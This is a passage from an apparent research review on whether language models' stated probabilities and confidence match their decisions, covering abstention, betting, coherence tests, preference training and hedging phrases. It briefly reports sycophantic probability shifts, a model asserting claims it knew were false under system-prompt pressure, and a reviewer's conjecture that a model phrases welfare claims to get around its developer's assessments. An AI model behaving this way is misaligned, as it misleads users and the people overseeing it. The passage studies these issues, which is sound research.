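Each question has its own α_j and β_j, which stay the same for every case. Only z changes from case to case, so if the equation predicts a model's decisions well, one number per case is enough to account for them. The researchers fitted the equation on some of the cases, then inferred z for new cases from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the likelihood answers from the decisions. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was much lower for weaker models.

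These predictions stayed accurate for the best models even when the researchers had fitted the equation to other domains and other wordings of the decision. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference, although a second number should have helped if the stated probabilities and the decisions had come from different quantities.

All the other answers together ordered pairs more accurately than guessing, and for the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of that improvement. Guessing orders 50% of pairs correctly, so if all the other answers together ordered 90% correctly, for example, and the stated probability ordered 87%, the stated probability would achieve 37 of the 40 percentage points of improvement, or about 93%.

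A model can rank cases consistently and still change its decision at the wrong point. The paper therefore estimated the value of z at which each model was equally likely to say yes or no, and compared it with the cut-off in the instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models examined closely, came closest to the instructed cut-offs. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off, and their cut-offs changed when the same problem was presented as a probability threshold, a pair of costs or a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision. The paper notes that this could be risk aversion, which also distorts the prices people name for bets.

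In two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, much of the belief behind a stated probability formed after the question was asked, though it still affected the decision. The researchers had each model reason about a case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Decisions were also usually easier to predict from probabilities that followed the same reasoning than from those that followed different reasoning about the same case.

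### Answering or abstaining

Medical diagnoses and Werewolf votes test event probabilities. For a model's confidence in its answer, the natural decision to study is whether it answers or abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 four-option factual questions, and later asked the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o answered 63.7% correctly when it had to choose. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly.

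The token probability of the option a model chose in the first round, recalibrated on other questions, predicted whether the model would abstain in the second round far better than the question's difficulty did. Adding the model's stated confidence, which the researchers collected separately, improved the prediction in all four models, even though stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

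To test for a causal link, Kumaran and colleagues steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. This doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, though. The steering direction came from comparing cases where the model gave its best answer a much higher probability than the abstain option with cases where the two probabilities were closer, so it may also have captured a tendency to pick the abstain option.

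In a final experiment, researchers told each model to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Models abstained more as the threshold rose, but few applied it accurately. At a threshold of only 46%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence, measured by recalibrated token probability, was 80%. Gemma rarely abstained at most thresholds under the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the most effective one. A model may have a usable confidence signal but fail to follow an instruction to use it unless the prompt is worded well.

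### Commitment and correctness

If stated confidence predicts abstention but is a mediocre guide to correctness, it may reflect what the model will do more than how likely it is to be right. Kumaran tested this with eight models, four of which reasoned in writing first. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told a decision would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to an imaginary user, or to abstain.

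Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well confidence predicted commitment and how well it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, the AUROC for commitment was 0.16 higher on average. For token probabilities, the average gap was close to zero. The gap for stated confidence was about the same in reasoning models as in other models, and it persisted when Kumaran removed a sentence encouraging caution from the prompt.

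A gap like this can appear even if stated confidence is purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model states 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally often, is right exactly that often at each level, and abstains when its confidence is below 75%. Its confidence perfectly predicts whether it commits to an answer, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.67, because some answers at 90% are wrong and some at 60% are right.

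Kumaran used the answer's token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence that it was right. For the four models that didn't reason before answering, he removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict and examined the rest.

| What remains | Median AUROC for commitment | Median AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, with token probability removed | 0.64 | 0.49 |
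| Token probability, with stated confidence removed | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The remainder of stated confidence predicted commitment in all eight combinations of model and question set, but it identified correct answers no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a component tied to commitment and separate from truth. The method depends on token probability being a good stand-in, which is more doubtful for reasoning models. Their stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probability did in four of the seven possible comparisons.

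The activations of Gemma 4 31B are consistent with this. Just after the model answered, and before any mention of abstaining, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether it would later commit or abstain. A probe for correctness reached only about 0.66, and the two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles. Activations from before the answer predicted the later decision much less well, with an AUROC of 0.68, so most of the signal seems to form when the model answers.

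Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along a direction linked to stated confidence, after removing the part it shared with token probability. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. The result indicates that stated confidence and the decision share a source inside the network, but it does not show that writing a high figure causes the model to answer.

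This evidence counts against reading a stated 90% as a sign that the answer is right, but it counts only slightly against the belief reading, because people also act on false beliefs. A tourist who is wrongly sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia will say so confidently and stand by it, so the tourist's confidence predicts commitment better than it predicts correctness. If a model's estimate of its own correctness contains errors that affect both the stated figure and the later decision, the part of stated confidence left over in Kumaran's analysis would predict commitment and not correctness. A partly mistaken belief about correctness and a separate readiness to commit would therefore look much the same in these data.

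### Penalties and persuasive displays

Someone who is 80% confident in an answer should give it when the penalty for a mistake is small and withhold it when the penalty is large. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that they would earn one point for a correct answer, get nothing for abstaining, and lose λ points for a wrong answer, with λ as high as 100. The scoring resembles the kind Kalai and colleagues proposed, but the prompt stated the penalty without the confidence threshold, so the models had to work out how confident they needed to be for answering to raise their expected score. That threshold is λ/(1 + λ), or 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

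The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for wrong answers grew. This is appropriate, because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be true. But the models also kept answering nearly every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's decisions to answer or abstain matched the rule implied by its stated confidence only 26% of the time when the penalty was 10 or more. The prompt told the models to provide their best answer, which may have discouraged abstaining, but adding an instruction to abstain when not confident enough made almost no difference.

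The researchers then applied the rule themselves, using the model's stated confidence in each answer to decide whether to count it. At penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this improved all ten models' scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode rose from −0.610 to −0.033 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But every model still scored below zero, the score for never answering. The models were so overconfident on these questions that most of the gain could have come from answering less often. The evidence for using stated confidence is stronger on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Averaged over all penalties, the rule raised GPT-5-nano's score there from 0.156 to 0.264, well above zero.

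Decisions can also change while the stated probability barely changes. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models questions that are close to unpredictable, such as whether the price of bitcoin would be higher in 30 days. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody could know. They gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% of the time when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators. In a related experiment, panels with invented indicators had about the same effect as real ones. The stated probabilities barely moved as the panels grew more elaborate.

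The contrast is less stark than it first appears, because Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment, even one like 52%, which makes almost no prediction about the price's direction. When only figures at least 15 points from 50% counted, the rate with the full panel was only 7.5%. The panel mainly changed whether the models treated the question as a request for a forecast. In Yamin and colleagues' terms, it made answering more attractive without changing the belief. Their framework doesn't allow for this, because it assumes the agent's utilities are fixed.

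### Bets and searches

Ramsey and de Finetti inferred a person's degree of belief from the bets they would accept. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) directly compared seven models' bets with their stated probabilities. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first test used a market that priced a fair coin's chance of landing heads at only 25%. Heads is underpriced, so someone with $100 who wants the most money on average should bet all of it on heads. Someone who wants to maximize the logarithm of their wealth, a more cautious goal, should bet a third of it. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got every version of this problem exactly right, and only Gemma 2 9B ever bet on the wrong side.

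The models did much worse on real questions from Metaculus. They first gave their own probability, then placed a bet in a separate prompt that showed the market's probability. A model that gives an event 70% when the market gives it 50% should bet that the event will happen. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not. Each model's bets mostly fell on the same side under both goals, average money and its logarithm, so the bets were not random.

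Seeing the market's probability could reasonably change a model's estimate, but that wouldn't explain the reversals. A model that moves part of the way from 70% towards the market's 50% should still bet on the event. Pal and colleagues suggest that the stated figure may not reflect the belief that drives the bet, or that the models may have no fixed belief. A third possibility is that the models followed a bad betting rule, such as always backing the likelier outcome. If a model gives an event 30% and the market gives it 10%, that rule would have the model bet against the event, even though betting on it is underpriced by the model's own estimate. The coin toss couldn't reveal this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier.

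*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) proposes using the size of a model's stake as a separate, machine-readable measure of its confidence. Pal and colleagues' results suggest that, at least for the models they tested, such a measure could not simply replace a stated probability.

In another of their experiments, the models answered trivia questions and could call a reliable search tool if they were unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for Mistral Small the correlation between searching and stated confidence was close to zero. Across all the experiments, better-calibrated models acted only slightly more consistently. The average correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17, though with seven models that figure is very uncertain. Models that did better at the tasks tended to be more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.51.

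### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement arises because the tests require different things of the stated probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* mainly tests whether a model is more inclined to screen the patient to whom it gives the higher probability. Only the order of the probabilities matters for that, so an ordinal scale, in Stevens's terms, is enough. To choose the right side of a bet, or to know when to abstain under a penalty of 10, the model needs a number that is accurate as a probability, and it must also work out the correct rule. A model that answers every question under a penalty of 10, whether its confidence is 60%, 80% or 95%, may have informative confidence figures but the wrong cut-off for abstaining.

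How closely a model's decisions follow its stated probability also seems to depend on the kind of probability. They follow it most closely when the probability is of an event, in tasks where the model judges a patient or a player. When the probability is the model's confidence in its own answer, the decision is also influenced by a strong habit of answering, which training tends to reinforce by giving no credit for "I don't know". That habit would explain why the models in Wang and colleagues' experiment kept answering whatever the penalty. It can't explain the Metaculus bets, which also concern events.

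Stronger models generally do better, and several of the discouraging results come from older or smaller ones. The newest model Pal and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, while *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found the best agreement in models from the GPT-5.6 family. The paper also found that describing a decision as a bet distorted mainly the choices of weaker models, which fits the poor results on Metaculus. But Gemini 2.5 Pro bet perfectly on the coin and still failed to match its own probabilities on real questions, so general ability doesn't fully explain the results. The studies used different models and different tests, and nobody has yet given the strongest current models all of these tests on the same cases.

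For the most capable models, an event probability and a decision about the same event probably depend on much the same thing in the model. That is evidence for the belief reading, at least for the kinds of one-off decisions researchers have tried. The decisions can still be bad, because the probability can be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that all the models tested were overconfident when predicting whether they would succeed at tasks. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. If a model gives itself a 90% chance of success but succeeds only half the time, acting on the 90% will lead it to take on many tasks it should have refused, even though its decisions follow its stated probability exactly.

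## Do a model's stated probabilities agree with one another?

If a model gives rain in Oslo a 60% chance in one conversation and dry weather a 55% chance in another, the two figures add up to 115%, so at least one must be wrong. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Checking for coherence doesn't require knowing the outcomes, having access to the network or assuming anything about the model's goals.

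### The Dutch book argument

De Finetti treated a stated probability as a price. Suppose the model will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. A bettor sells it both tickets for $1.15. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the bettor pays the model $1 and keeps 15 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. If the two prices added up to less than $1, the bettor would buy both tickets from the model instead.

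De Finetti's coherence theorem states that a Dutch book, a combination of bets that guarantees a profit, exists against the stated probabilities for any finite collection of events if and only if no probability distribution over the possible outcomes yields all of them. Andrews (2026) argues in *Revealed Rationality* that the theorem is therefore a good basis for evaluating models without answer labels. A computer can search every combination of bets using only the logical relations between the events. If none guarantees a profit, no further test of the same probabilities can show them to be incoherent.

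Language models don't trade at their stated probabilities, and their bets often conflict with them, so the profit only measures how incoherent the probabilities are. But incoherence also worsens a forecast's accuracy score, whether or not anyone bets. The nearest coherent pair to 60% for rain and 55% for no rain is 52.5% and 47.5%. Switching to that pair lowers the sum of the two Brier scores from 0.463 to 0.451 if it rains, and from 0.563 to 0.551 if it stays dry. Joel Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that incoherent forecasts always have a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens.

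### Fourteen questions about one stock

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, such as "a small fall" or "any rise". They asked each question in a fresh session and repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

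In one case the model gave a probability of 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to "a small fall or a small rise". The two separate probabilities add up to only 78.33%. A bettor could buy the two separate bets, sell the combined one, and make 1.1 cents for each dollar staked.

The average guaranteed profit per dollar was 0.2 cents for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. The profit also equals the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, where the size of a change is how far the most-altered probability moves. On average, making Mistral's 14 probabilities coherent would require moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

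Andrews and Sarkar then varied the request to GPT-OSS-120B. Its figures became less coherent when they added a news headline about the company, and also when they told it to start from the past frequency of each range and then use its judgement. Some irrelevant notes from the user raised the profit about tenfold. One of the most damaging was "my gut says the probability is around 70%", which appeared with every event, including pairs of opposites. If such a note pulls every figure towards 70%, the probabilities of an event and its opposite will add up to more than 100%.

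### Negations and averages

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested two models. Jev, from TypeSafe, returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B is an ordinary language model. They used 160 short texts, each with exactly one correct label out of three. A typical text was a pair of sentences, labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, the researchers asked in separate questions whether it applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, and the table shows how far the sums were from 1 across 480 pairs. For Qwen, the researchers recorded both the token probability of "yes" and a probability the model stated in writing.

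| Source of the probability | Average distance from 1 | Average sum | Pairs with both above 50% | Pairs with both below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.054 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 1.054 | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen, token probability | 0.293 | 0.736 | 4 | 196 |

A user can get the probability of a label by asking about it directly, or by asking about its negation and subtracting the answer from 1. With Qwen's stated probabilities, the two methods differ by 12 percentage points on average. The size and direction of the incoherence depend on which of Qwen's probabilities one reads, so some of it comes from how the probability is read rather than from the model's assessment of the text.

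Medical judgements allow a less obvious check. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% chance of being over 60, and puts the chance of disease at 50% if the patient is over 60 and 20% otherwise. Its probability of disease when it doesn't know the age should be the weighted average, 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 32%. This is the law of iterated expectation:

P(ill) = Σ_j P(ill | group j) × P(group j)

If the model states 45% instead, it is off by 13 points, more than a quarter of the stated figure. Yamin and colleagues calculated this relative error for the same models and diagnostic tasks as in their decision tests. Their baseline was a random forest, a standard statistical method, trained on the true rates of disease. The language models were typically much less consistent than the baseline, and no language model was the most consistent throughout. The baseline had an advantage because the true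 rates satisfy the law exactly.

### Repairing a forecaster's numbers

Even in systems built for forecasting, stated probabilities still disagree with one another. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 a news search and had it answer ForecastBench questions along with related questions written by another model. The probabilities for a question and its negation should add up to 100%. The mean squared error on these pairs was 0.047, the same as if every sum had been off by about 22 percentage points.

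Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set removed all the violations but improved the Brier score on the original questions by only 2.8%. Predd's result guarantees an improvement for the whole set of related forecasts, but any one of them can still get worse. In the Oslo example, the repair lowers the forecast of rain from 60% to 52.5%, which makes that forecast less accurate if it rains. Averaging ten runs of the forecaster improved the score by 6.6% and removed about half of the violations, so part of the incoherence came from random variation between runs.

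The best method trained a smaller model to read all the related forecasts, along with the reasoning behind each, and revise them. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and cut the three kinds of violation by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. GPT-5.1 had searched for news separately for each question, so its forecasts could conflict because they rested on different evidence, even if each faithfully reported what the model made of the articles it found.

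### What incoherence shows

Incoherent stated probabilities can't all be exact readings of one probability function, but they might still be inexact readings of one. Suppose a scale shows 10 kg for one suitcase, 12 kg for another and 19 kg for the two together. The first two readings don't sum to the third, but the suitcases still have weights, and a scale that adds 3 kg to every load would explain all three readings.

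Jev's errors look partly like this. It gave statements about a single label an average probability of 38%, when exactly one in three is true, but it was nearly right on average about the negated statements. Most of its distance from 1 therefore comes from a steady lean towards "yes" on one form of question, which a user could correct. Qwen's token probabilities are harder to explain this way. For the label that one sentence implies the other, Qwen gave an average of 11% to the label applying and 42% to its not applying. We can't tell from these two answers whether its probability that the label applies is 11%, 58% (100% minus 42%) or something in between.

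A model's activations might also contain coherent probabilities that get distorted when the model states them. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes to derive probabilities from the activations of 12 models, for statements alone and on the supposition that another statement was true. The statements concerned the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Few of the resulting sets of probabilities were exactly coherent, but most needed only modest changes to become so, with a median adjustment of 0.015 to 0.062 depending on the subject. This gives some support to the view that models have something like degrees of belief. However, the researchers trained the probe for suppositions on examples labelled by a logical rule, so some of the coherence may come from those labels. They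 also checked statements two at a time, which is an easier test than checking all of them together.

If incoherent people still have credences, incoherence doesn't show that a model has none. The students were incoherent too, since they gave a higher estimate for natural causes of death when the causes were listed separately. But models don't always make the same errors as people. When people judge three or more exhaustive possibilities one by one, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 100%. Jev's added up to 114%, but Qwen's token probabilities added up to 71%. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 100%.

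Coherence is very easy to achieve. A model would pass all of Li and colleagues' checks without reading the text if it answered 1/3 to every question about a single label and 2/3 to every question about its negation. A forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% tomorrow would also be coherent.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained a small model with a penalty for incoherence and a reward for correct answers to factual questions. In two of four runs, the model's probabilities became coherent but stopped tracking the truth. In one form of this collapse, every probability settled at 50%. Adding a Brier score on statements known to be true or false prevented the collapse in eight of ten runs. Dragonevskiy also found that some larger models seemed coherent partly because they gave almost everything a probability near 0 or 1, which automatically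 satisfies many of the coherence checks.

### One role or one conversation

One objection is that these tests compare probabilities that need not agree. A model playing a detective and the same model playing a sceptical judge may properly give different probabilities of guilt. Andrews accepts this, and recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing coherence only within that batch.

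That answers the objection about characters, but the models' probabilities still conflict. In the stock experiment, every question began with the same sentence telling the model that it was a probabilistic forecaster, and the baseline questions about each stock came with the same data. The irrelevant notes don't explain the conflict either, because the researchers compared answers given with the same note. Chance variation wasn't the main cause for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time.

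A defender could weaken the requirement further and ask for coherence only within a single conversation. If each conversation is a separate agent, as Goldstein holds, then two sessions that give 60% to rain and 55% to dry weather are no more incoherent than Nora and Per. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) shows how easily separate sources produce probabilities that add up to more than 100%. In one example, four components of an AI system were each assigned a different sector and estimated the chance that the year's largest stock-market launch by an American AI start-up would come from it. The four sectors covered every possibility, but no component had that information, and their answers added up to 250%. Kotawala also made each of four models' own answers coherent, then split 1,876 groups of related questions between the models. The combined answers were incoherent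 in 33% to 94% of groups, depending on how the questions were logically related.

GPT-OSS-120B does look much more coherent when judged within a single conversation. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one message, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. The model may have read all 14 answers from one distribution, or it may have picked probabilities for the four ranges on the spot and added them up, which is easy once the whole list is in view. Even in the first case, if each conversation has its own probabilities, the 60% a user receives applies only to that conversation, and another user who asks the opposite question may get an answer from a different distribution.

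A system that predicts text can even be correct to give a claim different probabilities in different contexts. Dragonevskiy imagines a body of text by two groups of authors, one asserting a claim and the other denying it. If the first group wrote 80% of the text in one style and 20% of the text in another, a perfect predictor will give the claim 80% after a question in the first style and 20% after one in the second. Both answers are right about the text. But the style of a user's question isn't evidence about the claim, so the two answers should agree if they are supposed to be about the world.

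Dragonevskiy tested whether small models' probabilities agree with one another by presenting the same propositions as yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English, and reading the token probabilities. For Qwen2.5-7B, bets on rewordings and negations made almost no profit when the propositions were about capital cities. When they were about the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, the median profit was between 0.43 and 0.48 per unit staked, close to the maximum of 0.5 that two conflicting answers can yield. The model's numbers for capitals could therefore be readings of a single probability function, but this is unlikely for its numbers about mountains and rivers.

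## How far does the number reflect the audience and the training text?

The hopes of the person asking, like the style of the question, aren't evidence about the claim. A stated probability is a social signal to the extent that it changes with those hopes while the evidence stays the same.

A user's opinion can be evidence, so a shift towards it isn't always a social signal. Suppose a model gives rain a 50% chance and the user then says she expects rain. If people like her say so before 60% of wet days and 40% of dry ones, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 60/40, and the model should move to 60%. Moving to 85% would make sense only if she were more than five times as likely to expect rain before a wet day as before a dry one. If she says only that she is dreading a wet wedding, the model shouldn't change its estimate.

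### Pressure from the listener

Katherine Atwell and colleagues compared models' probabilities with those required by Bayes' rule in *Quantifying Sycophancy as Deviations from Bayesian Rationality in LLMs* (2025). When the prompt indicated that the user favoured an outcome, the models' probabilities shifted significantly towards it. This shift sometimes took them further from what Bayes' rule required, and in a few cases brought them closer.

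Giving way to a user can also improve an answer. In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged three chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The chatbots gave way in 58.2% of cases, ending with a correct answer in 43.5% of all cases and a wrong one in 14.7%. How often a model changes its answer is therefore weak evidence of whether it is flattering the user. A change is stronger evidence when the user has offered no reason, as with Andrews and Sarkar's note that "my gut says" about 70%, which made one model's forecasts much less coherent.

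In a small informal test, a tester asked GPT-4o for the probability that AI alignment would be solved before 2040. The prompt described the audience as a researcher or a policy-maker, with or without an instruction to reassure them, and the tester ran each of the four versions eight times. The instruction to reassure raised the figure by nearly 30% for both audiences, while the choice of audience made little difference. Eight runs give only a rough estimate, and a model told to reassure someone may treat an optimistic figure as part of the task. But a policy-maker who saw only the answer could not tell that the instruction had raised it.

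Sometimes a model's statement changes while its assessment stays the same. A test called MASK records a model's stated belief, then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure from the user's message or the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's testing, Mythos 5.1 contradicted itself on 904 such prompts more often than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When the system prompt steered it that way, it would write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids, though it acknowledged in its reasoning that the claim was false. It went along partly because it considered the requests fairly harmless, so this may be closer to role-play than to deception. MASK tests plain assertions, but a system prompt could presumably lead a model to state an insincere 95%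 in the same way.

### How preference training can reward sounding sure

Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences. Raters see two replies to the same request and pick the better one, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score that predicts their choices. In the usual formula, the chance that raters prefer reply A to reply B depends on the difference between the scores:

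P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The chatbot then learns to write replies with high scores. Suppose raters choose the more confident of two otherwise identical replies 60% of the time. The confident reply's score must then be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the question is hard to check and raters pick a correct answer over a wrong one only 65% of the time, being correct adds ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. Sounding confident would then raise a reply's score about two thirds as much as being correct, even if the reply is wrong.

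Raters and reward models do seem to favour confident answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) examined human preference data used in training and reported that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) tested reward models by attaching high or low confidence scores to replies. The reward models tended to favour high stated confidence whatever the quality of the reply. Changing the reward to correct for this reduced calibration error without making the chatbots' answers noticeably worse, which supports the view that the reward was part of the cause of the miscalibration.

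Current models still have this problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Human preferences may not be the cause, since rewarding only correct answers also encourages confident guessing. Training doesn't always push towards confidence, either. The same model hedges heavily about its own mind, so it seems to have learned to express different levels of confidence on different topics.

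### What "likely" and "I think" are worth

Chatbots express uncertainty in words more often than in percentages. "Probably" could be as informative as a number if a model always used it at about the same level of confidence, even if people use the word differently.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured how often answers containing each confidence phrase were right. On one set of questions, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers and 20 were correct, so they gave the phrase a value of about 65%. They did this for seven models on seven sets of questions, then used the values to predict accuracy on new questions. The average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points when the new questions came from the same set and 17.7 when they came from a different one. It was 16.6 for percentages that the models stated directly.

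That comparison favors the words, as some comparisons favor probes, because the researchers used marked answers to set the value of each phrase but took the percentages at face value.

A phrase might also track a model's confidence even when that confidence poorly predicts whether the model is right. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each sentence a model wrote, they sampled further answers to the same question and had another model check how many contradicted the sentence. They took the share that did not contradict it as the model's confidence in the sentence, a form of sampling agreement. They then set the value of a phrase such as "I think" to the average confidence of the sentences containing it. On average across the 13 models, these values differed from the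 confidence of individual new sentences by about 0.12 within the same dataset and 0.20 on a different one.

Liu and Cohan also tested whether a model keeps its phrases in the same order of confidence from one dataset to the next. They used a rank correlation, where 1 means the order never changes and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Most models did well when the absence of any hedge counted as a phrase of its own, but when they removed it, the correlation fell sharply in most of the models shown here.

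| Model | Rank correlation, counting unhedged sentences | Rank correlation, hedging phrases only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The presence of a hedge is usually informative, but the choice between "probably" and "I think" is much less so. This may be true even of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most stable model. The confidence each of its phrases stood for shifted little between datasets, but it also differed little from phrase to phrase, so a reader would learn little from which one the model used. In most of the models, a phrase also stood for higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. Readers therefore have to interpret a chatbot's "likely" relative to the difficulty of the subject, which the word doesn't convey.

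Models also have to interpret other people's hedges, for instance when they summarise a report. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to put numbers on 14 expressions of uncertainty in sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". Readers can't know about the pets, so the number has to come from the word "likely". Seven of the ten models tested gave numbers similar to people's.

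The researchers then used statements that the reader could recognise as true or false, such as one about the capital of Peru. The question was still how likely the speaker thought the statement was, so its truth shouldn't have mattered. But it systematically affected the models' answers, and considerably more than it affected people's. The same thing happened when ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable". For the passage about human activity causing climate change, it wrote a headline beginning "Scientists Conclude", and for the one linking vaccines to autism, it wrote "Study Suggests Possible Link".

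The second headline misreported what the scientists in the passage thought, though an editor might want it to be cautious because vaccines don't cause autism. A user who asks how confident a document's author is may therefore get a mixture of the author's confidence and the model's. This is the reverse of what happens under user pressure, when the user's opinion affects a number that should be the model's own.

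### A probability that no outcome can check

Once the facts are known, researchers can measure how much an audience has distorted a model's probabilities for forecasts and trivia answers. Some stated probabilities are never checked against the facts. For example, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that, under a variety of prompts, the model would assign itself a 15–20% probability of being conscious. The model also said it was unsure where this assessment came from and whether it was valid.

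Later cards give probabilities that the model is a moral patient, a being whose experiences or interests matter morally in their own right. The average in automated interviews was 41% for Opus 5 and 24% for Claude Mythos 5. *Section 5*, a summary of the welfare findings for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives 5–40%.

| Model | Claim about itself | How Anthropic asked | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
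| Claude Opus 4.6 | Conscious | Automated investigation, varied prompts | 15–20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Moral patient | Three interviews with background documents | 5–40% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Moral patient | Automated interviews | 24% on average |
| Claude Opus 5 | Moral patient | Automated interviews | 41% on average |
| Claude Opus 5 | Moral patient | Three interviews with background documents | 15–35% |

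Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, found few surprises in that model's welfare assessment.

Anthropic attributes the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 to a philosophical view, since Opus 5 was more willing to say that a being could be a moral patient without conscious experience. The rise from 15% to 41% in the table therefore does not show that Claude thinks it is more likely to be conscious. The law of iterated expectation shows how much this difference in view could matter.

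Suppose both models give themselves a 20% chance of being conscious and treat every conscious being as a moral patient. If Mythos 5 gives a being without consciousness a 5% chance of being a moral patient, its total probability of being one is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 24%. If Opus 5 gives such a being a 26% chance, its total is about 41%, even though both models give themselves the same chance of being conscious.

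Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of these cards, suggests in *Claude Opus 5* that the model may have been discouraged from claiming consciousness in Anthropic's assessments, and that claiming moral status without consciousness is a way around this. Asking for each of these probabilities separately would help show where the 41% comes from, but not why the model holds its views.

### Steady answers and true ones

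Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives much the same result each time, and valid if the result depends on the thing the test is supposed to measure. Opus 4.6's figure stayed within a narrow range across different prompts, which is some evidence of reliability. But a figure that the model simply reproduced from its training text would be just as steady.

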